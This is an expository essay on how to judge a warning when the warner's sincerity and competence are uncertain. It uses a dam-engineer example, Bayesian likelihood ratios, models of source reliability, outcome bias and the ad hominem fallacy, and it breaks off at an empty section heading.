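# Judging the credibility of a warning when the motives and reliability of the warner are uncertain

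## What a listener has to decide when someone gives a warning

A warning is a claim that a harm is possible or likely, made so that someone will act to prevent it. Often the listener can check the claim, for example by smelling milk that is said to be off. When the listener cannot check in time, whether to believe the warning depends a good deal on the warner, the person or body that gives it. Disputes over such warnings tend to become disputes about the warner. One side says that the warner is unwell, is obsessed or stands to gain, and the other says that this is irrelevant.

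Philosophers treat believing a warning as a case of testimony, their word for learning something because somebody said it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* asks what reason a hearer has to take a speaker's word at all, since speakers can lie or be mistaken. With a warning, the listener also has limited time to decide, because the harm may arrive before they have finished checking.

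Suppose an engineer tells a town council that water is seeping through the foundation of the dam above the town. She says the leak gives the dam a one-in-ten chance of breaking this winter, and she wants the council to lower the reservoir. Nobody can inspect the foundation before summer. The dam's operator answers that she has slept badly for months and talks about little besides the dam, and that her own firm would probably get the repair contract. Suppose also that everything the operator says about her is true.

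### Four questions that sound like one

In the council chamber somebody will ask "Do we trust her?", and that runs together four questions:

1. Is the fault there?
2. Does the engineer believe that it is there? (This is her sincerity.)
3. Is she able to know? (This is her competence.)
4. What should the council do in the meantime?

Whether the warner is honest, whether the warning is true, and whether to act on it are separate questions, and almost any combination of answers is possible. An engineer can honestly mistake harmless damp for seepage, or make up readings to win the contract and happen to describe a real fault in the dam. A council that thinks the fault unlikely may still be right to lower the water if a flood would do far more harm than losing the electricity.

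The distinction between sincerity and competence comes from the theory of testimony. In *Against Gullibility*, the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls a speaker trustworthy about a particular statement if she believes what she says and is in a position where, if she sincerely said it, it would be true. This is narrower than the everyday idea of a reliable person because it covers only one statement on one occasion. Fricker points out that someone who is notoriously inaccurate about many things can still be right about what she had for breakfast, and that a generally reliable person can be wrong about a tricky subject or one she has strong feelings about. So the engineer might be right about the seepage even if she is wrong about why her colleagues avoid her, and twenty years of good work on bridges would not settle whether she has assessed this foundation correctly.

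Neither of the operator's two remarks is about the foundation. Bad sleep and a fixation bear on the warner's competence. The repair contract bears mainly on the warner's sincerity, although hoping for a contract can also bias an honest judgment.

Philosophers disagree about when a listener may believe what a speaker says. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reductionists hold that a listener first needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable. Non-reductionists hold that a listener may believe what people say unless she has a reason for doubt. Fricker is a moderate reductionist. She holds that a listener must always assess the speaker, but may assume the speaker is sincere while doing so unless signs of duplicity appear.

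Fricker draws a distinction that is more useful to the council than the quarrel itself. Some facts about a speaker are strong evidence that she is untrustworthy on the point at issue, while others only remove the hearer's right to assume that she is trustworthy. If the operator could show that the engineer had forged her readings, that would be strong evidence against trusting her. The repair contract is the weaker kind of fact. It obliges the council to examine her trustworthiness more closely, but it doesn't support the claim that the dam is sound.

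A listener has to check sincerity and competence in different ways. In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker thought that insincerity very often shows in a speaker's manner but an honest mistake does not, so judging competence takes some knowledge of the speaker's talents and failings. Her view of manner now looks optimistic. In *Unreliable Testimony*, she discusses experiments in which people try to tell from behaviour alone whether a speaker is lying, and she describes the results as generally pessimistic. She defends ordinary listeners by arguing that outside the laboratory they judge speakers by what they already know about the person and the setting. If she is right, the councillors will learn more by asking who else has seen the readings than by watching the engineer's face.

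### Putting numbers on the warning

Fricker's definition is all or nothing, since a speaker who meets both of her conditions must be right. Real engineers are competent and honest to varying degrees, so the council needs a few terms from probability. All the figures that follow are invented for the example.

The *prior* is the probability the listener gives the danger before hearing the warning. If inspectors have found a serious foundation fault in 2 of every 100 dams of this age and build, the council's prior is 2%.

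The *hit rate* is the probability that this person would give the warning if the danger were real. Suppose this engineer would report the fault at 80 out of 100 dams that have it. At the other 20, she would miss the signs, or see them and keep quiet. Her hit rate is 80%.

The *false-alarm rate* is the probability that she would give the same warning if the danger were not real. Suppose that, out of 100 sound dams, she would honestly mistake damp for seepage at 6 and invent or exaggerate a fault at another 4. Her false-alarm rate is then 10%. The 6 and the 4 correspond to honest error and intent to deceive, which Fricker treats as the two permanent sources of false testimony.

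The *likelihood ratio* is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 80 divided by 10, or 8. The engineer is eight times as likely to give this warning at a faulty dam as at a sound one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for combining this ratio with a prior, raises the council's probability of a fault from 2% to about 14%. People who ask only whether to believe her can't express both that the warning has made a fault roughly seven times as probable and that the dam is still more likely sound than not.

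The operator's remarks matter only so far as they change the 80 or the 10. If wanting a contract would lead her to invent a fault at 34 sound dams in 100, rather than the 4 we supposed, the false-alarm rate rises to 40% and, with nothing else changed, the ratio drops to 2. If her bad nights don't make her misread damp more often, they change neither number, even if the story is true. At the extreme, she would report a fault at every dam she visited. The ratio would then be 1 and the council would be back at its original 2%, because a worthless warning is not evidence for or against a fault.

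The prior already accounts for the rarity of foundation faults, so a councillor who concludes from that rarity that anyone who reports a fault must be unreliable has counted it twice. If he raises the warner's false-alarm rate to 40% on that ground alone, the probability of a fault comes out at about 4% instead of 14%. Fricker makes the same point, arguing that the hearer has to weigh the improbability of a claim against the reliability of the speaker, and should do so using the estimate of the speaker that she had before the claim came up.

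In practice, it is unclear where the 80 and the 10 would come from, since nobody has observed this engineer at 100 sound dams. A record of her earlier reports would help, but Fricker thinks that a track record is only the second-best guide, and that a hearer does better to work out why this speaker would say this thing now. Her example is a reliable friend who claims to have seen flying saucers. The friend may have gone mad, been tricked, be joking, or have really seen them, and the hearer wavers between these explanations. Suggesting that the friend has gone mad does not rule out that the claim is true, so the hearer has to ask how well each explanation accounts for what the friend said.

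These estimates are rough. If the councillors can only agree that the engineer's false-alarm rate is between 5% and 20%, the probability of a fault is between about 8% and 25%. That range is wide, but it still means the councillors can neither be certain she is right nor dismiss her warning.

### Four outcomes, and why a wrong warning may have been a good one

There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the dam has the fault and whether the council heeds the warning by lowering the water. For simplicity, we assume that lowering the water removes the risk completely and that a sound dam never breaks.

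| | The council lowers the water | The council leaves the water alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The fault is there** | No flood. The town loses a winter's electricity and avoids a one-in-ten risk. | A flood in one winter out of ten. In the other nine, no flood. |
| **The fault is not there** | No flood. The town loses a winter's electricity for nothing. | No flood and no loss. |

The town always stays dry in three of the four cells, and it stays dry nine times in ten in the fourth. By spring, the town will very probably have stayed dry whatever the state of the foundation, and somebody will say that the engineer was wrong. If the council took her advice, her critics can say that the town wasted its money, and until someone inspects the foundation, nobody can tell whether the town avoided a disaster or responded to a false alarm.

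Even if the council ignored the engineer and the fault was real, the fact that the dam held through the winter does not discredit her warning, because she gave only a one in ten chance that it would break. If engineers gave ten such warnings about ten separate dams, and every figure was right, there would still be about a 35% chance that none of the dams broke. Saying that the warner was wrong may mean only that the harm did not happen. To judge whether her warning was unreasonable, a listener has to check whether the evidence she had supported the risk she stated.

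People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome, as Baron and Hershey (1988) showed with medical decisions in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. They gave 20 University of Pennsylvania students short cases and asked them to rate each decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable), based on the quality of the thinking. In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8% of the people who had it. The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the decision and the odds were the same. Across all the matched pairs of cases, students rated the decision with the good outcome higher in 44% of comparisons and the one with the bad outcome higher in 9%.

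Twenty students is a small sample, and each saw both versions, so some could remember and repeat their earlier answers. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, who each saw only one version, and found a larger effect. It appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. Neither experiment was about warnings, but someone judging a past warning is in much the same position as those participants and has the same reason to distrust the feeling that the outcome settles whether the warning was justified.

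Baron and Hershey acknowledge that outcomes are sometimes relevant. When the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision, and stronger evidence if the decision-maker has a motive to hide what she knew. A judge can also learn from the outcomes of many similar cases, just as someone can learn how many cards in an unfamiliar pack are red by drawing from it repeatedly. If the engineer publishes her readings, the council can use them to judge the warning, this winter or ten years from now. If she asks the town to rely on her word, the council can fairly count a quiet winter as evidence against her, but it is weak evidence because the stated risk was only one in ten.

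### Cassandra

People whose warnings go unheeded are often compared to Cassandra, the daughter of King Priam of Troy in Greek myth, who correctly foretold disasters but could not get anyone to believe her. Homer's epics don't include this story, according to Ancient World Magazine's *Wretched Cassandra*, and the earliest familiar version comes from a play Aeschylus wrote a little before the middle of the fifth century BC. In the play, Cassandra promises herself to the god Apollo, receives the gift of prophecy and breaks her promise, and from then on she can't persuade anyone. In another version, which Perseids' *A Dictionary of Greek and Roman biography and mythology* traces to Hyginus, she made no promise, and Apollo punished her for resisting him.

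In Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, Cassandra arrives at the palace as a captive of the Greek king who sacked her city. The queen, who is about to murder them both, calls her mad, and the elders of the city call her frenzied. Cassandra then offers the elders something they can check, as a sensible warner would. She describes old killings in the royal house that a foreigner could hardly know about, and asks them to bear witness that she is right. They confirm it and marvel at her knowledge. When she says she has been unable to persuade anyone since she wronged the god, they answer, in Herbert Weir Smyth's 1926 translation, that to them at least her prophecies seem true enough.

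In Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, the elders accept that Cassandra is sincere and largely competent, but they stop following her when she turns from the past to the future. She tells them that they will see King Agamemnon dead. They hush her, hope that it may not be so, and ask what man is planning it, although she has been describing a woman. Then the king cries out from inside the palace, and twelve elders give their opinions in turn. Some want to break in at once. One objects that groans don't prove a death, and another that they should be sure of the facts before they get angry. They settle on finding out more, and then they see the bodies. They had come close to believing Cassandra, but they had not worked out what to do while they were unsure.

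The myth of Cassandra is a misleading guide for real listeners because its audience knows from the start that she is right, whereas the town council in the dam example doesn't know whether the engineer is right. Cassandra's false-alarm rate is zero, and a listener who knew that would be certain of the danger as soon as she spoke, however unlikely it had seemed and however wild her manner. No engineer has a false-alarm rate of zero, and the council doesn't know exactly what hers is.

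A "Cassandra" is by definition someone whose warning was true, so nobody can be called one until the danger has appeared. People who warned just as fervently of things that were never going to happen, and were also disbelieved, don't get the name and are mostly forgotten. An engineer who tells the council that people scoffed at Cassandra too has therefore given it no information about the dam, because people also scoff at warners who are wrong.

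## How far a doubtful source should change a belief

The dam example assumed a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, but a listener who doubts a warner rarely thinks in such numbers. He is more likely to think that she may know what she is talking about, or that she may be the sort of person who would say this anyway. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) expresses that kind of doubt as a formula. The paper is about scientific instruments that may be faulty, but philosophers and psychologists also use its model for people.

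Bovens and Hartmann suppose that the listener does not know which of two kinds of source he is dealing with. A reliable source reports a thing whenever it is so and never when it is not. An unreliable source is a randomiser, equally likely to report the thing whatever the facts are. Two numbers then describe a warner:

- *r* is the probability that the warner is reliable about this danger.
- *a* is the probability that the warner, if unreliable, would give this warning anyway.

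Suppose the danger is real. A reliable warner is certain to warn, which contributes r to the hit rate, and an unreliable one warns with probability a, which contributes (1 − r)a. The hit rate is therefore r + (1 − r)a. If the danger is not real, only an unreliable warner can give the warning, so the false-alarm rate is (1 − r)a. Dividing the first by the second gives

likelihood ratio = 1 + r / ((1 − r)a)

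The ratio rises with r and falls with a. It never drops below 1, so in this model a warning can be worthless but can't be evidence of safety. Setting r = 0.7 and a = 1/3 reproduces the earlier figures for the engineer at the dam.

### Three warners

Suppose three other people warn the council, in different years, of dangers it had thought only 1% likely. A surveyor has a 50% chance of being reliable and seldom raises alarms without cause. A hobbyist also seldom raises alarms without cause, but he has only a 10% chance of being reliable. An alarmist is as likely as the surveyor to be reliable, but if she isn't, she warns of nearly everything.

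| | r | a | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Surveyor** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 55% | 5% | 11 | 10% |
| **Hobbyist** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 19% | 9% | 2.1 | 2.1% |
| **Alarmist** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 95% | 45% | 2.1 | 2.1% |

In 10,000 occasions like the surveyor's, the danger would be real on 100, and she would warn on 55 of those. It would be absent on the other 9,900, and she would warn on 495 of those. Of her 550 warnings, 55 would be true, which gives the 10%.

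The hobbyist's and the alarmist's warnings leave the council's belief at the same 2.1% for opposite reasons, so each would need different evidence to be more credible. The hobbyist needs to show that he can recognise the danger, and the alarmist that there are things she doesn't warn about.

The dam operator's claims about the engineer matter only insofar as they change r or a. The repair contract might tempt her to report faults she hasn't found, which would raise a. It might also stop her looking carefully, which would lower r. A fixation on the dam could have either effect, or make her examine the foundation more closely than anyone else has, which would raise r. Calling her "obsessed" or "self-interested" doesn't establish which of these effects has occurred or how large it is.

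The number a, the probability of this particular warning, can be far smaller than the warner's general rate of error. Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, takes this point from the philosopher John Earman, whose example is a witness who says that John Doe has won the lottery. Suppose that a million people hold one ticket each and that the witness names the wrong winner one time in ten. If his mistakes fall on ticket holders at random, the chance that he would wrongly name Doe is about one in ten million, and his report raises the probability that Doe won from one in a million to about 90%. If he is a friend of Doe's who names Doe whenever he is wrong, his report raises it only to about nine in a million. Someone who has predicted the same disaster every year for a decade is like the friend, while someone who has never mentioned dams before and reports water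 at one particular joint is closer to the witness whose mistakes are random.

Palonen also considers a large number of reports of a common event and a single report of a rare one, assuming that witnesses are equally likely to be wrong about either. As the number of common-event reports grows, the probability that the rare event happened, given the one report, settles near 50%. Such a uniform record is evidence that the event is rare, but it is also evidence that witnesses seldom make mistakes, so it makes the single report more credible. Three earlier false reports of the rare event lower the probability only to about 20%. The result suggests that a long uneventful history is not enough to dismiss a warning. But it depends heavily on the assumption of equal error, which is weakest for warnings because fear and profit can produce false alarms without producing false reports that all is well.

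### The warning also changes what the listener should think of the warner

When the surveyor warns of a danger the council thought only 1% likely, the probability that she is reliable falls from 50% to about 9%. A reliable surveyor gives this warning only when the danger is real, so she had a 1% chance of giving it, while a randomiser had a 10% chance. The warning is therefore ten times as likely to come from an unreliable surveyor as from a reliable one.

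So the council should trust her much less than before and also think the danger ten times as likely. These two changes are consistent. There is a 9% chance that she is reliable, in which case the danger is certain, and a 91% chance that she is a randomiser, in which case the probability of danger is still 1%. The overall probability of danger is therefore about 10%.

Trust generally falls when the listener thought the claim less likely than a, and rises when he thought it more likely. The hobbyist and the alarmist each end with about a 1% chance of being reliable.

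A careful councillor could mistakenly count the improbability of the surveyor's claim twice. He notices that the surveyor is now only 9% likely to be reliable, puts 9% into the formula in place of 50%, and gets a likelihood ratio of 2 and a probability of danger of about 2%. The councillor who raised the engineer's false-alarm rate because faults are rare made the same mistake.

People judge speakers by what they say. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, showed participants short claims from various sources. One claim, that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, came from a clinical nurse specialist for some participants and from a drug addict for others. In the paired experiment, participants rated the speaker instead of the claim. Unexpected claims lowered people's opinion of the speaker,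 and their opinion of the speaker affected how much the claim changed their beliefs. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch compared independent sources with sources that shared a background, and also found support for Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people revise their view of a source.

### Whether listeners should do this

It is less clear that letting a claim count against its source makes people's beliefs more accurate. Much of the argument concerns a related model by the philosopher Erik Olsson and his colleague Staffan Angere. Their model has a range of sources, from those that are always right, through those that answer at random, to those that are always wrong, rather than the two kinds in Bovens and Hartmann's model. The listener divides his belief across that range and adjusts it after every report, according to how well the report agrees with what he already thinks.

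Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, tested this strategy by simulation. Their simulated listeners received ten reports from one source about one claim and revised both their belief and their trust after each. Other listeners kept their trust fixed at about two-thirds. When the listeners started with no information about the claim, the two groups ended up almost equally accurate. Neither group could detect a consistent liar. A listener who begins with mild trust and hears the same falsehood ten times finds the reports consistent with each other and, once he starts to believe them, with his own view.

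Merdes (2018), in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, concludes from the simulations that judging a source by how probable its claims seem fails systematically under unfavourable conditions, but can beat a fixed guess about the source's reliability when the listener's background knowledge is accurate enough. von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, report somewhat more favourable results for this strategy. For a council, this means that an improbable claim is a fair reason to doubt the warner only if the council had good grounds for thinking it improbable, and it may have no such grounds when the danger is of a new kind.

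Revising trust one report at a time causes a further error. Suppose the surveyor inspects again after her first warning and gives a second. The correct method is to return to the original r of 0.5 and weigh both warnings together. A randomiser who answers by chance each time would warn twice in a row only 1% of the time, so the probability of danger rises to about 50%. A councillor who starts instead from his revised figures, 10% for the danger and 9% for her reliability, gets about 18%. He treats the two figures as independent, although after the first warning the danger is certain if she is reliable. His reduced trust in her therefore leads him to give the second warning too little weight.

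Asher and Hunter's *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) describes a more serious way for a listener to become closed to correction. Their listener gets all his information from one source. He starts out 60% confident that the source is trustworthy, in which case its reports are 80% likely, and 40% confident that it is not, in which case the same reports are 20% likely. His trust rises to 86% after one new instalment, 96% after a second and 99% after a third, although he has checked nothing outside the source and the new instalments may only repeat the old ones. As his trust approaches certainty, he gives less and less weight to anything that contradicts the source or that the source leaves out.

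A listener could avoid this version of the problem by counting a repeated claim only once. Asher and Hunter therefore consider a harder case, in which the people behind the source answer every objection and also attack whoever raised it. They prove that, under their assumptions, an outsider has no guaranteed way to argue such a listener out of his view. They say their weakest assumption is that the listener accepts a new way of judging evidence only if he has no argument against it. They suggest that he should instead be suspicious of a source that attacks everything outside it.

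Both sides of a dispute about a warning can end up explaining away the evidence against their view. Councillors who hear about the engineer only from the dam's operator will have an explanation ready for each new reading she brings, as will residents who hear about the dam only from the engineer for each reassuring inspection. The town can split without anyone reasoning badly. Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that people can move apart on the same evidence because they began with different views of the sources, even if their opinion of the claim never affects how they read the evidence. A councillor who trusts the engineer and one who trusts the operator can both start out giving the warning a 2% chance of being true, hear both speak, and end up disagreeing.

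The solution is to find evidence about the warner that doesn't depend on how plausible her warning sounds. Courts do this routinely. *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (Neil, Fenton and colleagues, 2019) separates the facts that each side tries to explain from "source credibility evidence", which comes out in cross-examination and helps the court judge how far to rely on a witness. The council could ask how the engineer took her readings, and whether her earlier reports held up when somebody dug. The answers would change r and a even if everyone thought her claim absurd.

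### Several warners

If two independent surveyors, each with r = 0.5 and a = 0.1, warn of a danger that had a 1% probability, its probability rises to 55%, because their likelihood ratios multiply (11 × 11 = 121). The second warning also raises the probability that the first surveyor is reliable, which had fallen to 9%, back to 50%. A third independent warning would raise the probability of the danger to 93%.

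All of this requires the surveyors' reports to be independent. In *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, Bovens and Hartmann define two reports as independent if, for someone who already knew whether the danger was real, hearing one would not change the chance of hearing the other. Surveyors who inspect the dam separately may meet this condition even if they are friends. If the second surveyor has only read the first one's report and passed it on, she would have warned whenever the first did, so her warning adds no evidence and the probability of danger stays at 10%.

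Most real cases lie between 10% and 55%. Two surveyors may make separate inspections but use the same faulty gauge, or they may have learned from the same teacher to interpret damp as seepage. The second surveyor's warning then adds some evidence, but less than a fully independent warning would.

Independent warners seldom tell exactly the same story, and Bovens and Hartmann show that the degree of agreement matters. Their example is a search for a corpse in a city divided into 100 equally likely squares. In the first version, one source points to squares 41 to 60 and another to squares 51 to 70. In the second, the sources point to squares 50 to 60 and 51 to 61. The accounts overlap in ten squares in both versions, so the chance that both are true starts at 10%. If the sources are as good as the surveyors, it rises to about 81% in the first version and 92% in the second. Close agreement between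 people who have conferred should not raise the probability in this way, because conferring would produce agreement whether or not their accounts were true.

A second look by the same person is sometimes better evidence than a second opinion from someone new. Warnings from two independent hobbyists raise the probability of danger from 1% to only 4.3%, whereas two warnings from one hobbyist who inspects the dam twice raise it to 10.9%. Bovens and Hartmann explain that an unreliable source that rarely gives positive reports is unlikely to give two in a row by chance, so two from the same source are good evidence that it is reliable. In their model, the second look is stronger evidence when r and a are both low, and a new source is stronger evidence otherwise. The result holds only if an unreliable hobbyist's second answer doesn't depend on his first. If he is fixated on the dam, he will repeat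 his warning whatever he finds, and the council should keep its estimate at 2.1%.

More warnings from one person can even lower the probability of the danger. Suppose the alarmist reports signs of trouble instead of the trouble itself, and that each sign appears at half of all faulty dams and a tenth of sound ones. She reports a wet patch, and the probability of a fault rises from 1% to 1.4%. Then she reports a crack, and it falls to 1.3%. Bovens and Hartmann call this effect curious. It occurs because few dams show both signs, even among the faulty ones, so a person who finds every sign she looks for probably finds signs everywhere. The effect is strongest when the source is unlikely to be reliable, gives positive reports freely and reports weak signs.

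### Tracing where the reports came from

The council has to know who actually looked at the dam to tell whether it has two surveyors' findings or one surveyor's findings repeated. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in language models. These are computer programs trained to predict text, and they increasingly process summaries of other summaries. The researchers wrote artificial sets of reports and labelled each report as either a new observation or a copy of an earlier one. A perfect reasoner would respond only to the new observations.

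Huang and colleagues first trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on the correct probabilities for individual sets of reports. After eight relayed reports that contained no new evidence, Qwen3-4B's odds still shifted by a factor of about 2.75 on average, in one direction or the other. An upward shift of that size would raise a listener's belief from 10% to 23% through repetition alone. The researchers then also trained the models on matched sets, in which copies should not change the answer and a new observation should change it by the same amount however many copies came before. The shift after eight relays fell to a factor of about 1.1. Errors in responding to new evidence also fell, by 41% in one model and 44% in the other, which shows that the models had not simply learned to ignore everything.

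These experiments used artificial reports, and Huang and colleagues labelled each one with its source. A town council has to trace the sources itself, and the second surveyor may not know that the figure she is quoting came from the first. Still, the council can ask each person who warns it what they have personally seen or measured, and count only the independent answers.

### Where the formula stops being a good guide

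Like the engineer's hit rate and false-alarm rate, r and a are guesses. If the council can say only that the surveyor's r lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and her a between 0.05 and 0.3, her warning raises the probability of danger from 1% to somewhere between 2.4% and 32%. The formula can't narrow that range, but the council can use it to find which disagreement is responsible, so that two councillors who differ over a, for example, know what to investigate.

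Bovens and Hartmann suggest averaging over all the possibilities when listeners know only that their sources are more reliable than chance but imperfect. They treat every value of the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. One warning from a stranger then raises a 1% probability of danger to about 4.7%, and two independent warnings from equally reliable strangers raise it to about 15%. These figures are only a reasonable starting point, because weighting the possible values differently would change them.

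Dividing sources into perfect ones and randomisers is also too harsh on honest people. A reliable source in this model never errs, so if an engineer reported a fault, looked again and withdrew the report, the council would have to treat her as a randomiser and ignore everything she said about that fault, even though correcting mistakes is part of competence. Olsson and Angere's range of reliabilities handles this better because it allows a source to be right most of the time.

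Bovens and Hartmann also assume that a source's reliability is independent of whether its claim is true. This is plausible for a thermometer, but an engineer who has found a real fault above a town may sleep badly because of it. A council that lowers her r because she sleeps badly may then be treating an effect of the danger as a reason to doubt her warning.

Finally, a hostile source can be worse than the formula allows, because the formula's worst source is one whose warnings are unrelated to the facts. Someone who wants the reservoir emptied for his own reasons might warn mainly about sound dams, and his warning would then be a reason to think the dam safe. Olsson and Angere's model can represent a consistent liar of this kind, although the simulated listeners who began by trusting one never discovered that he was lying. A clever enemy would tell the truth when it served him and choose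 his words by what he expected the council to believe, so no fixed r and a could describe him. The council would have to work out what he gains from each thing he might say, or find evidence that did not come through him.

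## Judging the argument apart from the person

The town council can get evidence that depends less on the engineer's character by asking to see her readings. So far it has only her testimony. If she hands over the readings and a map of the gauges, and explains why they indicate a fault, the councillors will have an argument they can examine without first deciding what sort of person she is.

Most warnings mix argument and testimony. If an engineer supports her warning to a council with gauge readings, the council still has to trust that she didn't forge them or put a gauge in a puddle. But it relies on her for much less than if she had given only her word, and anyone with another gauge can check the readings.

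### Why evidence makes the speaker matter less

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning, compares argument with authority in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. In his example, a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who has occasional psychotic episodes each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener who hears only the claims reasonably gives the geologist's a 90% chance of being true and the boy's 10%. If both then present full technical cases that are equally good, and the references check out, the geologist has at best a minor advantage. But if one speaker has given a strong argument and another a weak one, learning that they have the same credentials does almost nothing to close the gap in how believable their claims are.

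Yudkowsky explains the difference with a causal chain:

truth → quality of the argument → what the expert believes

If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who see them come to believe it. A listener who knows only that an expert believes the claim can reason backwards along the chain, from the belief to a good argument he hasn't seen, and from that to the truth. Once he has the argument in front of him, the expert's belief adds nothing:

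P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

This is called *screening off*. Yudkowsky's example is a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90% of the time it is running. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

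The engineer's bad nights matter to the council in the same way, because a tired engineer is more likely to produce a bad argument. If the councillors have checked the argument and found it good, they no longer need to use her tiredness to guess whether it is.

Yudkowsky thinks listeners can never do without authority completely. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and some steps in an argument depend on a feel for the subject that takes thirty years to acquire. He would trust a claim about probability slightly more from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than from himself. But when he found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, the algebra was enough to show that Jaynes was wrong.

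### What the presenter leaves out

A listener can judge an argument apart from its author only if the listener knows how the author chose the evidence. Suppose each gauge at a sound dam has a 10% chance of reading high by accident, independently of the others, and the engineer shows the council three high readings. If she installed only three gauges, a sound dam would produce this result one time in a thousand. If she installed twenty and is showing the council the three highest, a sound dam would produce at least three high readings about 32% of the time. The council would see the same three genuine readings in either case.

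Her hope of a repair contract therefore still matters after she has presented data, because it might have affected which data she chose to present. The council can address this by asking how many gauges there were and what each one showed. It should ask the operator the same questions, since an operator who publishes readings only from the dry gauges can mislead the town just as badly.

### Listeners who can't tell a good argument from a clever one

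Yudkowsky assumes that the listener can follow the technical case. To anyone else, he says, the arguments are just impressive noises. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes being unable to judge such arguments. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found him obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds.

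He changed his approach after reading other eccentric historians. Several were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. At least some of the arguments that had convinced him were therefore wrong, and he could not tell which theories in this field were true by whether they convinced him. He decided to accept what professors of archaeology say and to stop weighing the arguments himself.

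In the terms used for the engineer, if a false argument is as likely to convince a listener as a true one, the likelihood ratio of "I found it convincing" is 1, and the listener should keep his prior. Alexander says that in such fields he refuses to admit even the slightest possibility that the argument is right, which goes further than his reasoning supports. With a ratio of 1, a listener whose prior was 2% should stay at 2% rather than drop to zero. And if true arguments convince a reader 90% of the time and false ones 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5, so finding an argument convincing is still weak evidence that it is right.

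Alexander acknowledges a drawback of his policy. He thinks most people sensibly refuse to be argued into anything that sounds weird, which protects them from swindlers, but he thinks only people who lack this defence can discover that something basic is wrong and get others to consider it. For a warning of an unfamiliar danger, the policy means waiting for the experts, and it fails if they haven't looked into the danger or if the danger arrives first.

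A councillor can test himself as Alexander did, by reading the best case for the opposite conclusion and seeing whether it convinces him just as completely. If it does, he should stop trying to judge the argument and find someone who can, preferably an engineer who works for neither side. He would again be relying on testimony, but from someone who has no contract at stake and has not been losing sleep.

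### When an attack on the person is a fair argument

An *ad hominem* argument ("against the person" in Latin) attacks whoever makes a claim rather than the claim. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* lists three variants: calling the speaker stupid, bad or unreliable (abusive), casting suspicion on the speaker's motives (circumstantial), and pointing to a contradiction between the speaker's words and deeds (*tu quoque*, or "you too"). The dam operator has used the first two, and would use the third if he found out that the engineer had just bought a house below the dam.

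The *genetic fallacy* is the broader mistake of judging a belief by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene occurred to him in a dream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of how benzene behaves, and the dream is not evidence for or against it.

C. S. Lewis called a related habit *Bulverism* in an essay of the 1940s. In it, a boy called Ezekiel Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother tells his father that he says so only because he is a man, and Ezekiel concludes that arguments don't need to be refuted. A Bulverist assumes that his opponent is wrong and explains why he made the error without first showing that he did. Lewis argued that one has to show that a man is wrong before explaining why. If a man believes he has a large bank balance, others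 have to do the sum to find out whether this is wishful thinking, because studying his state of mind won't tell them. If the sum shows that he is mistaken, his psychology may explain the mistake.

Lewis's rule works when an argument can be checked without relying on the person who makes it. Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, compare two cases. In the first, a woman urges a friend to invest in her company, and someone objects that the woman is a sociopath. In the second, a doctor tells a patient to stop smoking, and someone objects that the doctor smokes. The objection to the investment seems reasonable because an outsider cannot see the company's books and has little to go on but the woman's word. The objection to the doctor is worthless because the evidence that smoking is harmful is public and doesn't depend on her.

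The philosopher Douglas Walton also holds that personal attacks can be fair. Oaksford and Hahn quote his view that the proper function of an ad hominem is to attack the arguer's credibility in order to criticise her argument. Walton judges such an attack by whether the charge is true, whether character is relevant to the kind of discussion under way, and whether the critic concludes only that the argument deserves less weight, rather than that everyone should reject it whatever other evidence supports it. The operator's attack meets the first condition, since everything he says about the engineer is true. It would meet the second while she was asking the town to rely on her word. It fails the third if he concludes that the dam is sound.

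### What experiments show about personal attacks

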